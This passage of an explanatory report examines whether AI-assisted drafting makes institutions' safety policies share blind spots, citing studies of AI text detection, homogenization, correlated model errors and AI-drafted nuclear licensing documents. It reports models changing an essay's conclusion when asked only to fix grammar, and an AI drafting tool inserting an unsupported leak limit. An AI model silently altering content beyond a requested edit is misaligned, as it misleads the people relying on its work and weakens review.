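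The principles are advice, and Fourie and colleagues present no test of whether policymakers who follow them produce better policies. They are also written for one institution at a time. Two ministries could follow all five, use the same model, consult the same outside experts and publish policies with the same gap. If each ministry's disclosure named the model, an outsider could at least see that both had used the same one.

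## Experiments on writers who use the same models

The use of ChatGPT on South Africa's draft AI policy became known only after outsiders found false references in it. Institutions rarely announce that a model helped to write a document, so researchers have to estimate how common this is from the text. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for complaints, job advertisements and press releases published between January 2022 and September 2024. By the end of that period, about 24 percent of the text in corporate press releases on the distribution service Newswire was attributed to models, compared with about 16 percent on its rival PRNewswire and nearly 14 percent in United Nations press releases. The same method wrongly flagged up to about 3 percent of press-release text from before ChatGPT existed.

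### How researchers estimate AI use

These estimates describe a whole collection of texts and can't show which ones a model wrote. They rely on the fact that models favour certain words. Suppose a word appears in 10 percent of texts by people and 40 percent of texts by models. If it appears in 16 percent of this year's press releases, models probably wrote about a fifth of them, because a mixture of four-fifths human text and one-fifth model text would produce that figure. In general,

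q = (1 − β)·h + β·m

where q is the share of all texts that contain the word, h is the share among human texts, m is the share among model texts, and β is the proportion of texts that models wrote or edited.

Researchers can estimate h from documents written before ChatGPT's release, but m is harder to estimate because it depends on which model people use and what they ask it to do. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) notes that two teams who measured m by prompting models got 35 percent and 18 percent for the same computer-science abstracts.

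Holzwarth and colleagues avoid the problem by setting m to its maximum, 1, which gives a minimum for β of (q − h)/(1 − h). In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50 percent of biomedical abstracts, compared with the 33 percent that earlier trends predicted. Writers therefore used models for at least 0.17/0.67, or 25 percent, of the abstracts. A well-chosen set of words gives a better estimate than one word, because nearly every text edited by a model will contain at least one of them, so the true value of m is close to 1. By this method, 89 percent of biomedical papers from December 2025 contained some AI-assisted writing, compared with 52 percent for 2024 as a whole.

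The 89 percent figure is the share of papers in which a model helped with any part, whereas Liang and colleagues estimated the share of text written with a model's help, so the two figures aren't comparable. The trends are easier to compare. Liang and colleagues found that growth had levelled off by 2024, but could not tell whether use had peaked or models had become harder to detect. In biomedicine, at least, use kept growing through 2025.

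Government documents show much less sign of AI. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, ran about 3,000 documents from ten American and Chinese sources through Pangram, a commercial AI detector whose maker helped fund the study. The average share of text that Pangram flagged as AI rose from almost nothing in 2021 to 5 percent for the American sources and 7 percent for the Chinese ones in early 2026. China's internet regulator, which writes many of the country's rules on AI services, had one of the highest figures, 13 percent. Pangram found no sign of AI in the US Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules. But that sample included only documents that mentioned AI, 86 of them from 2026, so it is weak evidence about transport or pipeline rules.

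Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) found a similar gap on the web. About 10 percent of the pages in its July sample showed significant signs of AI authorship, compared with around 1 percent of pages on US government sites in its 2026 samples. Both figures include many pages older than ChatGPT. If safety policies resemble press releases, models have probably already written much of their text, but if they resemble federal rules, the effects described below may have barely begun.

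### Measuring variety

Consider three instructions that might appear in a safety policy:

- **A:** Staff must leave by the nearest exit when the alarm sounds.
- **B:** On hearing the siren, employees should evacuate through the closest door.
- **C:** Staff must wait by the nearest exit when the alarm sounds.

The simplest way to compare them is to count the words in each, leaving out common ones such as "the" and "must", and take the cosine between the lists of counts. A and B have no remaining words in common, so they score 0. A and C share five of their six remaining words, so they score 5/6, or 0.83. But A and B are the same instruction, while following C in a fire could kill people.

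Counting key points gives the opposite result. A reader lists the instructions in each text, then divides the number that two texts share by the number that appear in either. A and B both tell people to leave when they hear the alarm and to use the nearest exit, so they score 2/2, or 1. A and C share no instructions, so they score 0. This measure is better for safety, but someone has to decide what counts as a key point, which takes a lot of reading in long documents.

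Most experiments use a compromise called an embedding, a list of numbers like those SBERT produced for the universities' AI policies. An embedding should place A close to B despite their different words, but it may also place A close to C because both are about exits and alarms.

Similarity scores based on embeddings or word counts can miss an omission in a long document. Suppose a policy describes 40 hazards at equal length, each in its own vocabulary, and an editor deletes three of them. The word-count cosine similarity between the old and new versions is √(37/40), or about 0.96. Embeddings work differently, but they may also change little when a few paragraphs are removed. A high score therefore shows that two texts cover mostly the same topics, but not whether one omits something vital.

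### Better texts, less variety

In the best-known experiment on how models affect a group's writing, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) gave some story writers plot ideas from a model. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) reports that these writers' stories earned higher ratings for creativity than stories written without help, but were significantly more similar to one another. According to *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), Vishakh Padmakumar and He He found a similar loss of diversity when people wrote with a model. Writing with a model is closer to how an official would draft a policy than taking plot ideas from one.

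*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, April 2026) is a meta-analysis that pools 61 results from 19 studies comparing people working with AI against people working alone. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives a small average effect of d = 0.334, meaning that AI-assisted work was more alike by about a third of a standard deviation. If the likeness scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen score from the AI-assisted work would exceed a randomly chosen one from the unassisted work about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

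*Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker in open-ended exercises, like listing creative uses for a paperclip. Listing the hazards at a chemical store is much more like the transport problem than the paperclip exercise. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found a small effect outside the laboratory, in essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. There were hints that people's ideas stay more alike after they stop using a model, though few studies had tested this.

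The losses look larger when a model works alone. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared ideas from people with ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 in five datasets. The models' ideas were less varied in all five, by 0.38 to 5.54 standard deviations. In three studies of essays by Moon, Green and Kushlev, each human essay added two to eight times as much variety to the collection as a GPT-4 essay did. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) notes that most research on the variety of model output compares text by a model alone with text by a person alone. Those results apply to an institution that adopts a raw draft. The meta-analysis is the better guide for an institution whose staff write with a model's help.

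Institutions that choose different models may still get similar drafts. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests of the kind that people really send to chatbots, and they report detailed results for 25 models. They used embeddings to measure how similar the answers were. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. The 25 models' 1,250 answers to a request for a metaphor about time formed two visible clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a small one around time as a weaver.

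Answers to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but that comparison exaggerates the problem, because any two descriptions of an iPhone case, one of the requests in the study, will resemble each other more than either resembles a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this, and they did not ask people to answer the same requests. Dolan reports that Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave the same tests of verbal creativity to 22 models and 102 people, and found that the models' answers were significantly more alike than the people's. Using several vendors therefore probably gives institutions less variety than using several human drafters, whether or not the models also make the same mistakes.

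How much diversity is lost depends partly on what the model supplies. *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation* repeated Doshi and Hauser's experiment with plots from ten different AI personas and found that the stories could keep their variety.

### Changes of style and changes of conclusion

If models only made policies sound alike, safety would suffer little, and readers might even benefit. The best evidence that models change style but not content comes from *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025). In that study, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polished texts that people had written before ChatGPT, including 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 scientific papers. Across the datasets and models, polishing reduced the variance in the complexity of the writing by 21 to 50 percent.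 The content seemed to survive, since 87 percent of the rewritten texts scored above 0.95 for similarity to the original.

Sourati and colleagues also looked for the change in published writing. They measured the complexity of about 318,000 Reddit stories, 380,000 local news articles and 80,000 computer-science abstracts, month by month from 2018. The variance in complexity fell in all three after ChatGPT's release. For the stories and abstracts, the amount of AI text in earlier months helped to predict the fall. The variance among abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT's release, but it fell faster afterward.

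The variance of the news articles dropped as soon as ChatGPT came out, but Liang and colleagues found that AI use in other kinds of writing took three or four months to surge, so AI is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Changes in AI use also did not significantly predict changes in the articles' variance. Sourati and colleagues suggest that professional editing and house standards may protect newspapers from some of AI's effect, which would be encouraging for institutions that review their policies carefully.

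In the main experiment of *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, 100 Americans wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five had no access to a model, and 55 could use GPT-4o mini as they liked. Twenty-eight of those 55 wrote most of the essay themselves, including 12 who refused to let the model generate any of it. Their essays resembled those of the group without a model. The other 27 relied on it heavily, and the proportion of essays that took no side was 69 percent higher among them than in the group without a model. They also felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with the result.

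Participants chose how heavily to use the model, which weakens this finding. People with no strong view about money and happiness may be more likely both to let a model write the essay and to take a neutral position. A second test avoids this problem. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 86 students wrote essays on self-driving cars and revised them after an expert commented on their drafts. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three recent models and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. The students made small changes in many directions, while the models made larger changes, mostly in one direction, and tended to make the essays more favourable to self-driving cars.

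This happened even when the researchers asked for only minimal edits or grammar corrections. One student concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, removed the "perhaps" and added that the country was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. A similar edit to a safety policy could turn "do not enter the tank" into "do not enter the tank until it has been ventilated", which reads better but permits entry that the writer meant to forbid.

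The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Sourati and colleagues inferred from high similarity scores that the content had survived, but two texts can score above 0.95 and still reach different conclusions, as the example of the 40 hazards suggests. They also used older models. In the other study, the models had been told to act on an expert's comments, and a student's opinion about self-driving cars is easier to shift than a fact about a chemical. Its results therefore don't show that a model changes a list of storage temperatures as freely as it changes an argument.

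Moon, Kushlev and colleagues propose in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening* that models make the wording of texts more varied while the ideas become more alike. They tested this on personal statements by 372,793 college applicants, written before and after ChatGPT's release. Their hypothesis is nearly the opposite of what Sourati and colleagues found. If it also holds for safety policies, anyone who judged the policies' diversity by their wording would think they were becoming more diverse.

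Some similarity is good. Many of the words that Holzwarth and colleagues associate with models are uncommon English words, such as "exacerbating". Before 2023, biomedical papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers used these model-associated words far less than papers from other countries did, but by 2025 the gap had nearly closed. Models could similarly help a safety officer who writes in a second language, and colleagues would be less likely to misread an instruction.

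### Company filings before and after ChatGPT

US companies have to describe the main risks to their business in public filings. These sections are the closest thing to a list of hazards in any large body of institutional writing. Some companies now have models write the first draft. Slack-Jorgensen (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Financial Reporting and How Company Leadership is Catching Up*, gives ON Semiconductor and Hewlett Packard Enterprise as examples, citing The Wall Street Journal. Irons, in *The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure*, found that AI-like text in company disclosures increased significantly after the release of GPT-4 in early 2023.

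*When AI writes risk*, an article that one of the researchers wrote for the Spanish business school Esade, describes a study of more than 5 million sentences from the risk sections of company filings made between 2019 and 2024. The number of sentences that appeared to be AI-generated rose by 38 percent after ChatGPT's release. That figure is a relative increase, not the share of text written by models. Sections with more AI involvement were shorter and easier to read, but they were also more standardised, repeated more from year to year and gave less detail about the company. Investors traded less after such filings, and prices took longer to adjust.

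This is the most direct evidence so far that AI drafting may remove substance from an institution's account of its risks. But a company whose risks have hardly changed has little new to report, and it may use a model to write the section for that reason. Investors would then react weakly to the lack of news, whoever wrote the text. Risk sections were also notorious for boilerplate long before 2022.

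In contrast, *More Than Human*, a study of what executives say in earnings calls, found that AI-generated language was associated with smaller errors in analysts' forecasts and a stronger market response to results. Managers with the most reason to mislead investors used it less. The subject matter may explain the difference. An earnings call explains figures that analysts will soon check against later results, so vague passages are quickly exposed. A safety policy is much more like a risk section, which describes events that may never happen.

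None of these studies isolates the effect of AI drafting. Comparing documents from before and after November 2022 isn't enough, because interest rates rose sharply in the same period and companies everywhere began to write about the same new risk, AI. Their filings would have come to share passages even if people had written every word. A stronger study would follow institutions that adopted AI drafting at different times and compare the changes in each one's documents at adoption with changes at institutions that hadn't yet adopted it. Researchers would also have to list the risks in each document, because less specific wording can suggest that a risk is missing but doesn't prove it. No such study of safety policies seems to exist.

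### From essays to safety policies

Using a model should reduce variety less in hospital infection policies than in essays about happiness by volunteers, who have no house rules to follow and face no consequences if their essays are bland. Templates and regulations have already removed much of the variety in policies that a model could remove, and the specialists who review a draft can put back what it leaves out. In the self-driving experiment, the experts' comments made the models' changes less uniform but did not prevent them.

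Expertise is only partial protection, however. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* also examined reviews of papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference that prohibited AI-generated reviews. The reviewers were specialists, and senior colleagues could see their names. Pangram classified 21 percent of the reviews as AI-generated. The researchers took about 9,000 papers that had received one human review and one generated review, and used another model to extract the strengths and weaknesses mentioned in each. Generated reviews mentioned clarity and importance less often and reproducibility more often. Their scores were also a point higher on average. The models changed which considerations experts included in a professional document, and this is much more like omitting a hazard from a safety policy than changing its style.

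The effect of AI drafting depends largely on which parts of a policy people give to a model. Holzwarth and colleagues compared random 255-word passages from different sections of biomedical papers. In December 2025 they found signs of AI in 68 percent of passages from discussion sections but only 32 percent from methods sections, where researchers set out exactly what they did. If safety staff behave similarly, models will write more of the introduction than of the instructions for shutting a valve. A list of hazards falls somewhere between the two, because it is technical but also requires somebody to think of things that have not happened yet, which is the kind of task people most often want ideas for.

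Models very likely make institutions' wording more alike. It is fairly likely that they also make the substance more alike, but to a lesser degree and mainly where staff let the model write the first draft. The resulting increase in r, the correlation between institutions' misses, is unknown because a similarity score can't be converted into a rate of shared omissions. To measure it directly, researchers could give 20 safety teams the same description of a site, let half of them draft with a model, and record which hazards from a specialist's list each team missed. The teams with a model might well miss fewer hazards on average, so the researchers would also need to check whether those teams missed the same ones.

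## Whether different models make the same mistakes

If one shared model gives many institutions the same blind spots, they could use models from different companies instead. This would help only if those models make mistakes on different questions. Jiang and colleagues found that different companies' models write similar answers to open-ended requests, but similar prose can still contain different mistakes. Researchers can check whether the mistakes overlap by testing the models on questions whose right answers are already known.

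### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards of exam-style questions and on rating how well résumés fit job descriptions. Good models agree on most questions because both are right, so the leaderboard analysis included only questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, where each question has three wrong options, the two models chose the same one 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent by chance. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reported a test in which models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

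These figures show which mistakes two models make when both err, but not how often both err. They are useful for false assumptions and useless measures, because a policy can be wrong about a valve in many ways. Two policies that both omit the valve have made the same mistake, so for omissions, how often both models err matters more.

Kim and colleagues also used regression to estimate how much each characteristic of a pair of models adds to the pair's agreement when the other characteristics stay the same.

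| Pair of models | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Different companies, average accuracy | 40% | 60% |
| Same company | +7 points | +2 points |
| Same base architecture | +8 points | No data |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5 points | +14 points |

Models of similar size also agreed more. On Helm, which includes the well-known commercial models, accuracy mattered far more to agreement than which company made the model. An institution that switches from one company's best model to another's therefore reduces this agreement only slightly. It still benefits from using an accurate model, because more accurate models make fewer mistakes to share.

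For the résumés, Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers. Each used a randomly chosen model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had chosen independently, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 percent. Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for the job, and sensible employers would have rejected them too.

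### Hard questions or shared blind spots

Models could fail together just because some questions are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards using a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

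However, the method infers difficulty from the models' own failures. If every model fails a question because of the same weakness, the method classes the question as hard, and the shared weakness doesn't appear in the results. Jo and colleagues showed this by analysing OpenAI's models alone, which seemed to share almost no errors until they added other companies' models. They concluded that the Hugging Face models share some errors beyond what difficulty explains, and that the Helm data are inconclusive.

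If every model misses a hazard, every policy will omit it, and the accident will be the same whether the models missed it because it is hard to foresee or for some other reason. The reason does affect how much AI is to blame, since people may find the same hazard just as hard to foresee.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent models and measured difficulty separately. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which answer was better in each of 400 pairs. On average they were right 92 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. When one model erred, another erred on the same pair roughly three times in five. Across six leading models, the average correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models from Google, so using models from different companies did not lower the correlation.

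Hossain and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty from the failures of five weaker models. Adjusting for difficulty barely changed the correlation between the leading models' errors. The correlation between leading and weaker models' errors was only 0.07, so pairing a strong model with a weak one would give nearly independent errors, but the weaker models were right only 66 percent of the time. The test also counts any answer other than the benchmark's preferred one as an error, so some of the shared errors may be defensible preferences that the models have in common.

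### When every model fails

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how much it helps to use models whose errors are less correlated. They asked 15 models to judge whether claims were true and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity instead of their written answers. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and it rose slightly when the verdicts were read another way.

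The earlier formula explains why. For two institutions it becomes

P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

With an error rate p of 0.2, reducing the correlation r from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the joint risk for two institutions from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Keeping r at 0.36 and reducing p to 0.15 lowers it to 6.8 percent. So a pair of institutions may gain more from a slightly better model than from a different one. With five institutions, the p² term becomes p⁵, which is negligible. The same reduction in r then lowers the joint risk by more than a quarter, from 7.2 to 5.2 percent.

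That last calculation assumes that the correlation between pairs of models determines how often the whole group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) points out that in general it does not. Suppose that three models each get half of all questions wrong, and that any two of them fail together on a quarter of the questions, as independent models would. All three might fail on the same quarter, with a different model failing alone on each of the other quarters. Or a different pair might fail on each of three quarters, with no model failing on the fourth, so that the three never all fail together.

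Chen therefore counted how often all the models failed on the same problem, which is the closest existing measurement to a count of shared omissions. All 67 models, from 21 providers, failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2 percent. Some of the 17 may reflect mistakes in the answer key, which would make every model look wrong.

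How often every model failed the same question depended on the question's format. Chen found no multiple-choice science question that every model got wrong. When models answered 79 of these questions without seeing the options, every model failed the same 10, or 12.7 percent. Drafting a safety policy resembles the second format because nobody supplies options that include the right answer. With only 10 such failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 6 to 22 percent, and a panel of five models graded the answers.

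### Forecasting errors and their effect on people

Predicting events resembles writing a safety policy more than answering exam questions does. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82.

The questions closed between 2019 and 2025, so the models' training data might have included some of the answers. Spiro flagged 27 percent of the questions as probable leaks because all three models were nearly certain of the correct answer. Excluding those questions raised the average correlation from 0.77 to 0.78. The check would not detect an answer that had leaked to only one or two models.

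A more serious problem is that Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0. Both models' errors include the same outcome, so they would correlate even if the forecasts were unrelated. If half the events happen and two people guess at random around 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86. Correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 are therefore weak evidence of shared mistakes. Stronger evidence is that all three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

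Spiro then looked for signs that the models' errors had reached human forecasters. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he compared the Metaculus community's forecast just before the release with its forecast the following February. The community's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but they also moved towards the actual outcomes. After he allowed for that, they moved only about 2 percent of the distance to the models' forecasts, which is indistinguishable from zero.

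This doesn't show that people resist a model's mistakes. The study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size, and it used forecasts that the models made in 2025, which nobody could have consulted in February 2023. The Metaculus community was far more accurate than the models, so it had little reason to defer to them, unlike an official with a deadline and a fluent draft.

Medical experiments suggest that experts often pass mistakes on. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced radiologists and from 80 to 20 percent among the least experienced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason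 to trust the rest.

As with the HHS notices, omissions seem harder to catch than false statements. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 51 percent of planted false positives but only 40 percent of planted false negatives. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, reports that human editing cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. It adds that omissions may be especially hard to find.

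By contrast, the randomised trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors whose patients had used the chatbot and the notes of other doctors. This may be because the doctors could question the patients themselves. Someone editing a draft policy may have no source of information except the draft, unless they visit the site.

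### Why models err alike

Spiro suggests three causes: overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback, and similar design. The evidence is strongest for training data. Spiro sorted the questions into five topics and compared the models' average bias on each with that of the Metaculus community before ChatGPT. The two sets of biases correlated at 0.87, and on technology both groups overestimated the probability of a "yes" by 25 points. With only five topics this could be chance, but it suggests that the models learned their errors from what people had written. If so, people who drafted separately already shared some of those errors, and AI adds less to r than the correlation between models suggests.

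*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) also points to training text. It reports 12,000 answers from four companies' models about the features of some 300 writing systems. The models differed in accuracy but tended to err in the same direction on a given feature, attributing it to scripts too often or too rarely.

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) reports an experiment on the role of training data. The researchers took a model trained only to predict text and taught it to follow instructions with about 1,000 examples, including 30 metaphors, none of them about time. The model still developed a favourite metaphor for time, a river. When they added an example that compared time to a sandwich, the model kept writing about rivers. An implausible metaphor took hold only after they had included it five to seven times. They concluded that later training reveals and amplifies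 preferences from the original text but rarely creates them. The experiment tested metaphors in one small model, so it is only indirect evidence about errors.

The evidence on training with human feedback is mixed. Hossain and colleagues trained three small models on people's preferences, and the correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. But *The One-Word Census* (2026) cites research that traces the similarity among a single model's answers to this kind of training. The effect of model design is harder to isolate because nearly all leading models are transformers, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT. Kim and colleagues found that models with the same base architecture agreed more, but such models often also share training data.

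If training data is the main cause, changing supplier will help least with hazards that few people have written about.

### Models that behave differently

Models differ in some ways that matter for safety. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play a game about competing AI companies. In each round, a player could develop safely, or move faster and earn more while raising the risk that the winner would lose everything. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 17 percent of the time, two Claude models 22 and 33 percent, GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent, and three Gemini models 73 to 83 percent. People averaged 56 percent.

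Most models each stayed within their own narrow range, while people covered almost the whole scale. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven patterns of play. People's games included all eleven, but every game by Claude Opus 5 fit one of two. GPT-5.4-nano was the exception, with about half its games fitting no pattern. If these patterns carried over to policies, institutions that all used the same model would take much the same risks, and using models from several companies would restore some variety.

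The game has no correct answer, though, so it measures attitudes to risk rather than mistakes. A cautious model and a reckless one could both overlook the same hazard. The players also may not have followed the game properly. When Pham and colleagues audited another model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled 97 percent of the rules but worked out the next state of the game correctly only 22 percent of the time. The researchers describe their findings as exploratory.

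Some evidence suggests that models also vary on questions with right answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that when small models estimated unknown quantities, the errors in repeated estimates by one model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for estimates by different models. Changing models therefore helped, although at 0.59 even 30 estimates are equivalent to only about 1.65 independent ones. In the Colombian law test, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 percent of the questions and the best single model on 90.5 percent, but at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. A safety team that asks several models to list hazards needs only one of them, rather than a majority, to mention a hazard, provided somebody recognises that it matters.

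### Hazards without an answer key

All these tests except the game depend on known answers. A researcher can mark an exam question at once and a forecast once the outcome is known. Nobody has a complete list of the hazards at a port to check a policy against, and people may discover a missing hazard only after an accident, or never. The tests also supply each question, whereas the writer of a safety policy has to think of it. A model that would correctly answer a question about whether two chemicals react may still fail to mention the reaction in a storage plan.

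Researchers could use past accidents as part of an answer key by giving several models a description of a site as it was before an accident and recording which models list the hazard that caused it. Leakage would be a greater problem here than it was for Spiro, because the accident reports are probably in the models' training data. The researchers would need accidents that happened after the models' training ended, and there may be few of these for any one kind of site. They would also need policies that people wrote for the same sites without AI, to check whether every safety officer also missed the hazards that every model missed.

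## When drafter and reviewer both use AI

Nobody has a complete list of a site's hazards, so an institution relies on reviewers to notice what its policy leaves out. Reviewers help most when their blind spots differ from the drafter's. If the drafter and reviewer use the same model, or two models that make similar mistakes, the review may miss the draft's errors.

Suppose a draft contains 10 errors and an independent reviewer catches 80 percent of them, leaving two. If a reviewer who uses the same AI model as the drafter catches only 40 percent, six remain. Both rates are assumptions, and nobody seems to have measured them for safety policies. At these rates, an AI-assisted draft would have to start with about three errors instead of 10 for the weaker review to leave about two.

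The outcome also depends on whether the AI check replaces the independent reviewer or comes first. If the AI checks the draft first and the independent reviewer still catches 80 percent of the remaining errors, an average of 1.2 errors survive (10 × 0.6 × 0.2). This average is probably optimistic, because errors that get past one check tend to be harder to find.

Nuclear licensing is a good case because the law separates the drafter from the reviewer. A company that wants to build a commercial reactor in the United States submits a safety analysis, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews it. Both sides have begun to use AI.

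### AI drafts of reactor safety documents

Idaho National Laboratory (2025), a US government research centre, announced in July that it would use Microsoft's AI services to generate engineering and safety analysis reports. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) tested the resulting tool on one chapter, a general description of a plant and its safety case. The plant was an imaginary gas-cooled reactor inside a real test building at the laboratory. The tool ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and could look things up in the design documents.

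Those documents allow the building to leak no more than 5,500 cubic centimetres a second under test pressure. The draft gave the limit as 10,500, a figure that appears in none of the sources. It also described boric acid control and emergency core cooling, which belong to other types of reactor, and gave an output of 600 megawatts, although the building can hold reactors of at most 20 megawatts. One reviewer suspected that the model was generalising from larger gas-cooled reactors. Endacott and Leonardi described something similar in their scheduling agent, which gave every user the average user's calendar. A hazard analysis written this way would cover the dangers of a typical reactor and might miss those of the one on the site.

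Nuclear safety analysts caught these errors because they knew the design. They still considered the chapter an acceptable first draft and estimated that it would save about half the usual time, though nobody timed a team writing the same chapter by hand. The trial might have gone better if safety specialists had written the prompts and the tool had been able to read tables and figures in the source documents.

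Sinha Roy and colleagues also had two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write one section of the chapter. Both gave the correct leak rate, so a reviewer with either model and the design documents could probably have caught GPT-4o's mistake in seconds. An omission would have been harder to catch. GPT-5.2 received full marks for factual correctness even though it left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong. That omission matters less in a section on major structures than it would in a hazard analysis.

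Claude received full marks on all four measures. The passage the evaluators quoted to illustrate its technical detail describes a two-out-of-four vote among safety channels but lists only three. There may be a good explanation, such as a fourth channel in another rack, but the evaluators do not mention the mismatch.

The tool's settings also affect how generic a draft is. Users choose how closely a passage in the source documents must match a request before the tool passes it to the model. At a threshold of 20 percent, the draft included plausible features, such as a secondary control centre, with no clear basis in the documents. At 100 percent, it omitted specific details, including the wind and snow loads. If many applicants kept the same default, their drafts could share the same weaknesses even though each applicant used its own documents.

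In March, the Department of Energy (2026) announced a more ambitious demonstration. Gordian, a tool from the startup Everstar, had turned the safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor into 208 pages of an NRC licence application in one day, which normally takes a team four to six weeks. Gordian also identified information that the application still needed, and an expert who checked the output judged it rigorous. This helps catch omissions, but a tool that compares a document with the NRC's requirements can't be expected to find a hazard that the requirements don't mention.

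Converting an existing analysis can also carry its errors into the new application. This risk has mattered more since October 2026, when the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants reuse analyses and test data from reactor demonstrations run by the Departments of Energy and War. According to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. This is a sensible protection against reusing text that doesn't fit the new reactor, provided that somebody who knows the site lists the differences.

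### Speed, consistency and the case for a ban

Drafters and reviewers are both under pressure to work faster. Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025) describes an executive order by President Trump that gives the NRC 18 months to reach final decisions on reactor applications. The Department of Energy attributes part of the licensing delay to repeated manual reviews and minor clerical changes, which can take years.

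Two organisations that are developing the tools estimate large savings. *Evaluation of AI Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026), from the National Reactor Innovation Center (NRIC), the government programme behind the Idaho project, projects that linking design data to safety documents could halve both drafting time and review cycles. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026), from Argonne National Laboratory, estimates that a new process for exchanges between applicants and the NRC could take 65 percent less time and up to 77 percent less labour.

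AI drafting could also improve safety by making documents more consistent. The same pressure limit may appear in dozens of places in an application, and a tool that takes it from one database each time should prevent contradictions. Reviewers would then have fewer clerical errors to correct and more time to examine hazards. In the Idaho trial, however, the function for checking a whole document was not working, and the analysts found inconsistencies between sections.

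The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, wants the government to stop using AI in nuclear permitting. Its *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* argues that licensing requires operators to show that they can control a plant's risks throughout its life and to take responsibility for doing so. The institute says generative AI makes mistakes in that process more likely. It also objects that the government is relaxing long-established safety thresholds at the same time. If so, there is less safety margin to absorb an error that survives review.

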